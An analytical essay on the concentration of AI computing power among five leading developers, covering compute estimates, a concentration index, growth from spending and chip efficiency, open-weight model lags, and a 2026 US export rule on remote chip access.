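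Anthropic's figure relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips used 52% of the power and delivered 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while the other chips delivered 977:

1,380 megawatts × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) = 1.19 million H100-equivalents

A rival's memo is an imperfect source. It implies that Anthropic had about three quarters as much power as OpenAI, although Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% as large. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it also uses cheaper chips.

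The use of AI chips can change quickly while their ownership stays the same. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceXAI's whole Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If applied to the December figures, that deal alone would raise Anthropic's share of the five companies' compute from 19% to 24% and cut SpaceXAI's from 10% to 5%.

### What a concentration index would add

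Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares. For the five developers, it is

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200

Five equal developers would score 2,000, and a single developer with all the compute would score 10,000. The five are therefore fairly close to equal. Calculating the index every year would show whether one of them was gaining a much larger share than the others.

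But the index leaves out the compute that other organisations use. In a worldwide index, based on shares of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, the same five developers would account for only about 325 points. Calculating the rest would require knowing how the remaining compute is divided. The index also does not show which developer has the most compute. If Google DeepMind were at the top of its interval, it would have 46% more compute than OpenAI, but the index would rise only to about 2,450.

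A concentration index that covers only the leading AI companies can fall while their share of the world's compute rises. OpenAI had 1.8 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2024 and 1.5 times as much a year later, so the two became more equal. Over the same year, their combined compute grew almost fivefold while the world's tripled, so their share rose.

That can't continue for long. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's triples. Their share after t years is

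20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

It doubles in 2.4 years and reaches 80% in 4.8. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the world's supply of chips.

### How much of the gap comes from money

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the $8.945 billion it spent in the first half of the year, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

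Multiplying the growth in spending by the 49% yearly improvement in chip price-performance gives a rough growth rate for capacity. The table also includes a developer with a constant budget.

| | Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in price-performance | Yearly growth in capacity | Capacity after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4-fold | 1.49-fold | 6.0-fold | 36 times |
| OpenAI | 3-fold | 1.49-fold | 4.5-fold | 20 times |
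| Fixed budget | none | 1.49-fold | 1.49-fold | 2.2 times |

On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 78% of Anthropic's growth in capacity and 73% of OpenAI's. Better chips help all three developers equally, so the widening gap between these two and the developer with a fixed budget comes entirely from spending. Anthropic's spending quadruples each year, so after two years its capacity has grown 16 times as much as that developer's.

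The calculated rates are close to Epoch AI's estimates of capacity growth in 2025, which are 4.5-fold for OpenAI and 5.7-fold for Anthropic. The match is less meaningful for Anthropic, because Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2024 capacity from the company's spending.

The table probably overstates the growth in capacity for 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that about $5 billion of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter came from short-term contracts. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. If the premium were 50%, the $5 billion would buy as much compute as $3.3 billion would under a multi-year deal.

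### Signs that capability is spreading

Other developers' models are still not far behind in capability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that from January 2026 to the middle of the year, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on its capabilities index. The average difference was similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had grown slightly since October 2025 and varies by skill. In October 2026, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity was six to seven months behind.

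The earlier formula for how long a smaller investor waits can help interpret these lags. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and chips 1.49-fold, a four-month lag is what one would expect from a developer with about half the leader's training budget:

(6 × 1.49)^(4 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.1

A lag of six and a half months corresponds to a budget about 30% of the leader's. Open-model developers who spend less must be catching up in some other way, such as by using better methods or training on the answers of stronger models. The short lag is therefore good evidence that capabilities spread quickly, but weak evidence that cheaper chips are the reason.

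People who could never afford to train a model can also use an open-weight one if they have enough chips to run it. But they still depend on a developer that can pay for the training and chooses to publish the weights.

The MLPerf results are more limited evidence that computing power is spread among several companies. Cloud companies including CoreWeave, Oracle, Microsoft and Google entered the June 2026 round, so several suppliers outside NVIDIA can run fast, well-tuned training systems, but the entries don't identify who rents them.

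### The US rule on remote access

Renting gives a developer access to efficient chips only if the law allows it. US export rules long restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not the use of those chips over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers the rules, said in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips it couldn't import by renting them in a third country.

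Under a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from using foreign data centres to get around the existing restrictions.

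According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), compute counts as significant when its total processing performance exceeds 12 million. Like Epoch AI's price-performance figures, this measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the number format. The table applies the threshold to three chips, using the format that gives each its highest score.

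| Chip | Score per chip | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 85 |

At 40% utilisation in BF16, 757 H100s could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about 143 days. A run of 10^26 operations would take them more than ten years. The limit is therefore high enough to train a model like the best open ones of 2024, but too low for today's largest runs.

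Better chips don't raise this ceiling, because each one uses up more of the allowance. A Chinese company that stays within the limit can pay less rent per operation but can't rent more peak throughput. Better software still helps, because the limit applies to peak throughput, not the throughput achieved in practice. Raising utilisation from 40% to 50% would cut the 143 days to 114.

A company might try to rent a permitted amount from each of several data centres, but the rule counts linked centres together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Training one model across several centres could well meet those conditions.

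The rule doesn't require a licence for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Data centres that already provide significant compute to the affected companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule's effect will depend on how often the government grants licences.

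Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for a company whose headquarters or parent company is in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. If Brazil's government wanted to buy the H100 cluster that Malagon and colleagues priced, its supplier would need a licence. Renting from an American cloud company in Brazil could be simpler, but that company would own the cluster.

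Chinese developers could turn to domestic chips, but China's capacity is limited. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

### Does efficiency cause concentration?

Between early 2024 and the end of 2025, compute ownership became more concentrated and chips became much better value. Two ownership figures aren't enough to show whether one caused the other, because several other things also changed.

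The timing suggests that cheaper chips were not the main reason the industry grew. Performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year until mid-2024. Yet the amount of computing capacity that companies added grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, according to Epoch AI. Since 2024, it has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year, even though performance per dollar roughly doubled when buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

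Rental prices also suggest that low prices were not what led the leading developers to buy more compute. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year, yet Anthropic still greatly increased its spending. Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause of the price increase.

Demand is a more plausible explanation. In June, Epoch AI roughly estimated that demand for AI models' output was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. Developers with popular models can use their revenue to rent more chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

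Access to capital also matters, because developers commit to data centres years before the revenue arrives. Nolan reports that at the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier. Smaller developers can't borrow on that scale, so they would have fallen behind even if chips had never improved.

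Shortages favour the same large buyers. Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging limited AI chip production in 2025. Advanced packaging joins a chip's pieces of silicon together. When factories can't make enough chips, buyers that order early or pay more are the most likely to get them. Export rules also exclude some buyers, however much they are willing to pay.

The amount of computing a company gets from its power supply depends on how efficient its chips are. OpenAI's data-centre power roughly tripled in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity grew 4.5-fold because newer chips do more work per watt. A company that can't get more electricity can still add computing capacity by replacing its old chips. Most of OpenAI's growth came from additional power, though, which also required money and suitable sites.

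Google provides the best evidence that efficiency can affect ownership. In 2025 its capital spending of about $90 billion ranked third among the hyperscalers, behind Amazon and Microsoft, but it owned more AI compute than any other company. Much of Amazon's spending, though, went to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Google spent about $12–13 billion on TPUs that year. At Epoch AI's estimated prices for the TPU v6e and the GB300, the same money would have bought only about 40% as much peak throughput from NVIDIA.

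In Google's case, efficiency probably increased concentration, although part of the company's advantage comes from avoiding NVIDIA's profit margin. But Google had to be large first, because only a very large buyer can afford to design its own chips. Concentration can therefore also lead to efficiency.

These records can't show the effect of compilers, because an H100 counts as one H100-equivalent whether its owner reaches 20% or 40% of its peak speed. Useful computing is more concentrated than the chip counts suggest if large developers have better private software, and less concentrated if public compilers have helped small developers more.

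A better test would compare similar developers before and after a change that helped only some of them, such as a compiler update that sped up one type of chip. Researchers would need to know what each developer spent, which chips it used and how large its training runs were. Epoch AI's estimates of chip use cover only five very large developers. Small developers, which might benefit most from cheaper training, rarely publish such figures.
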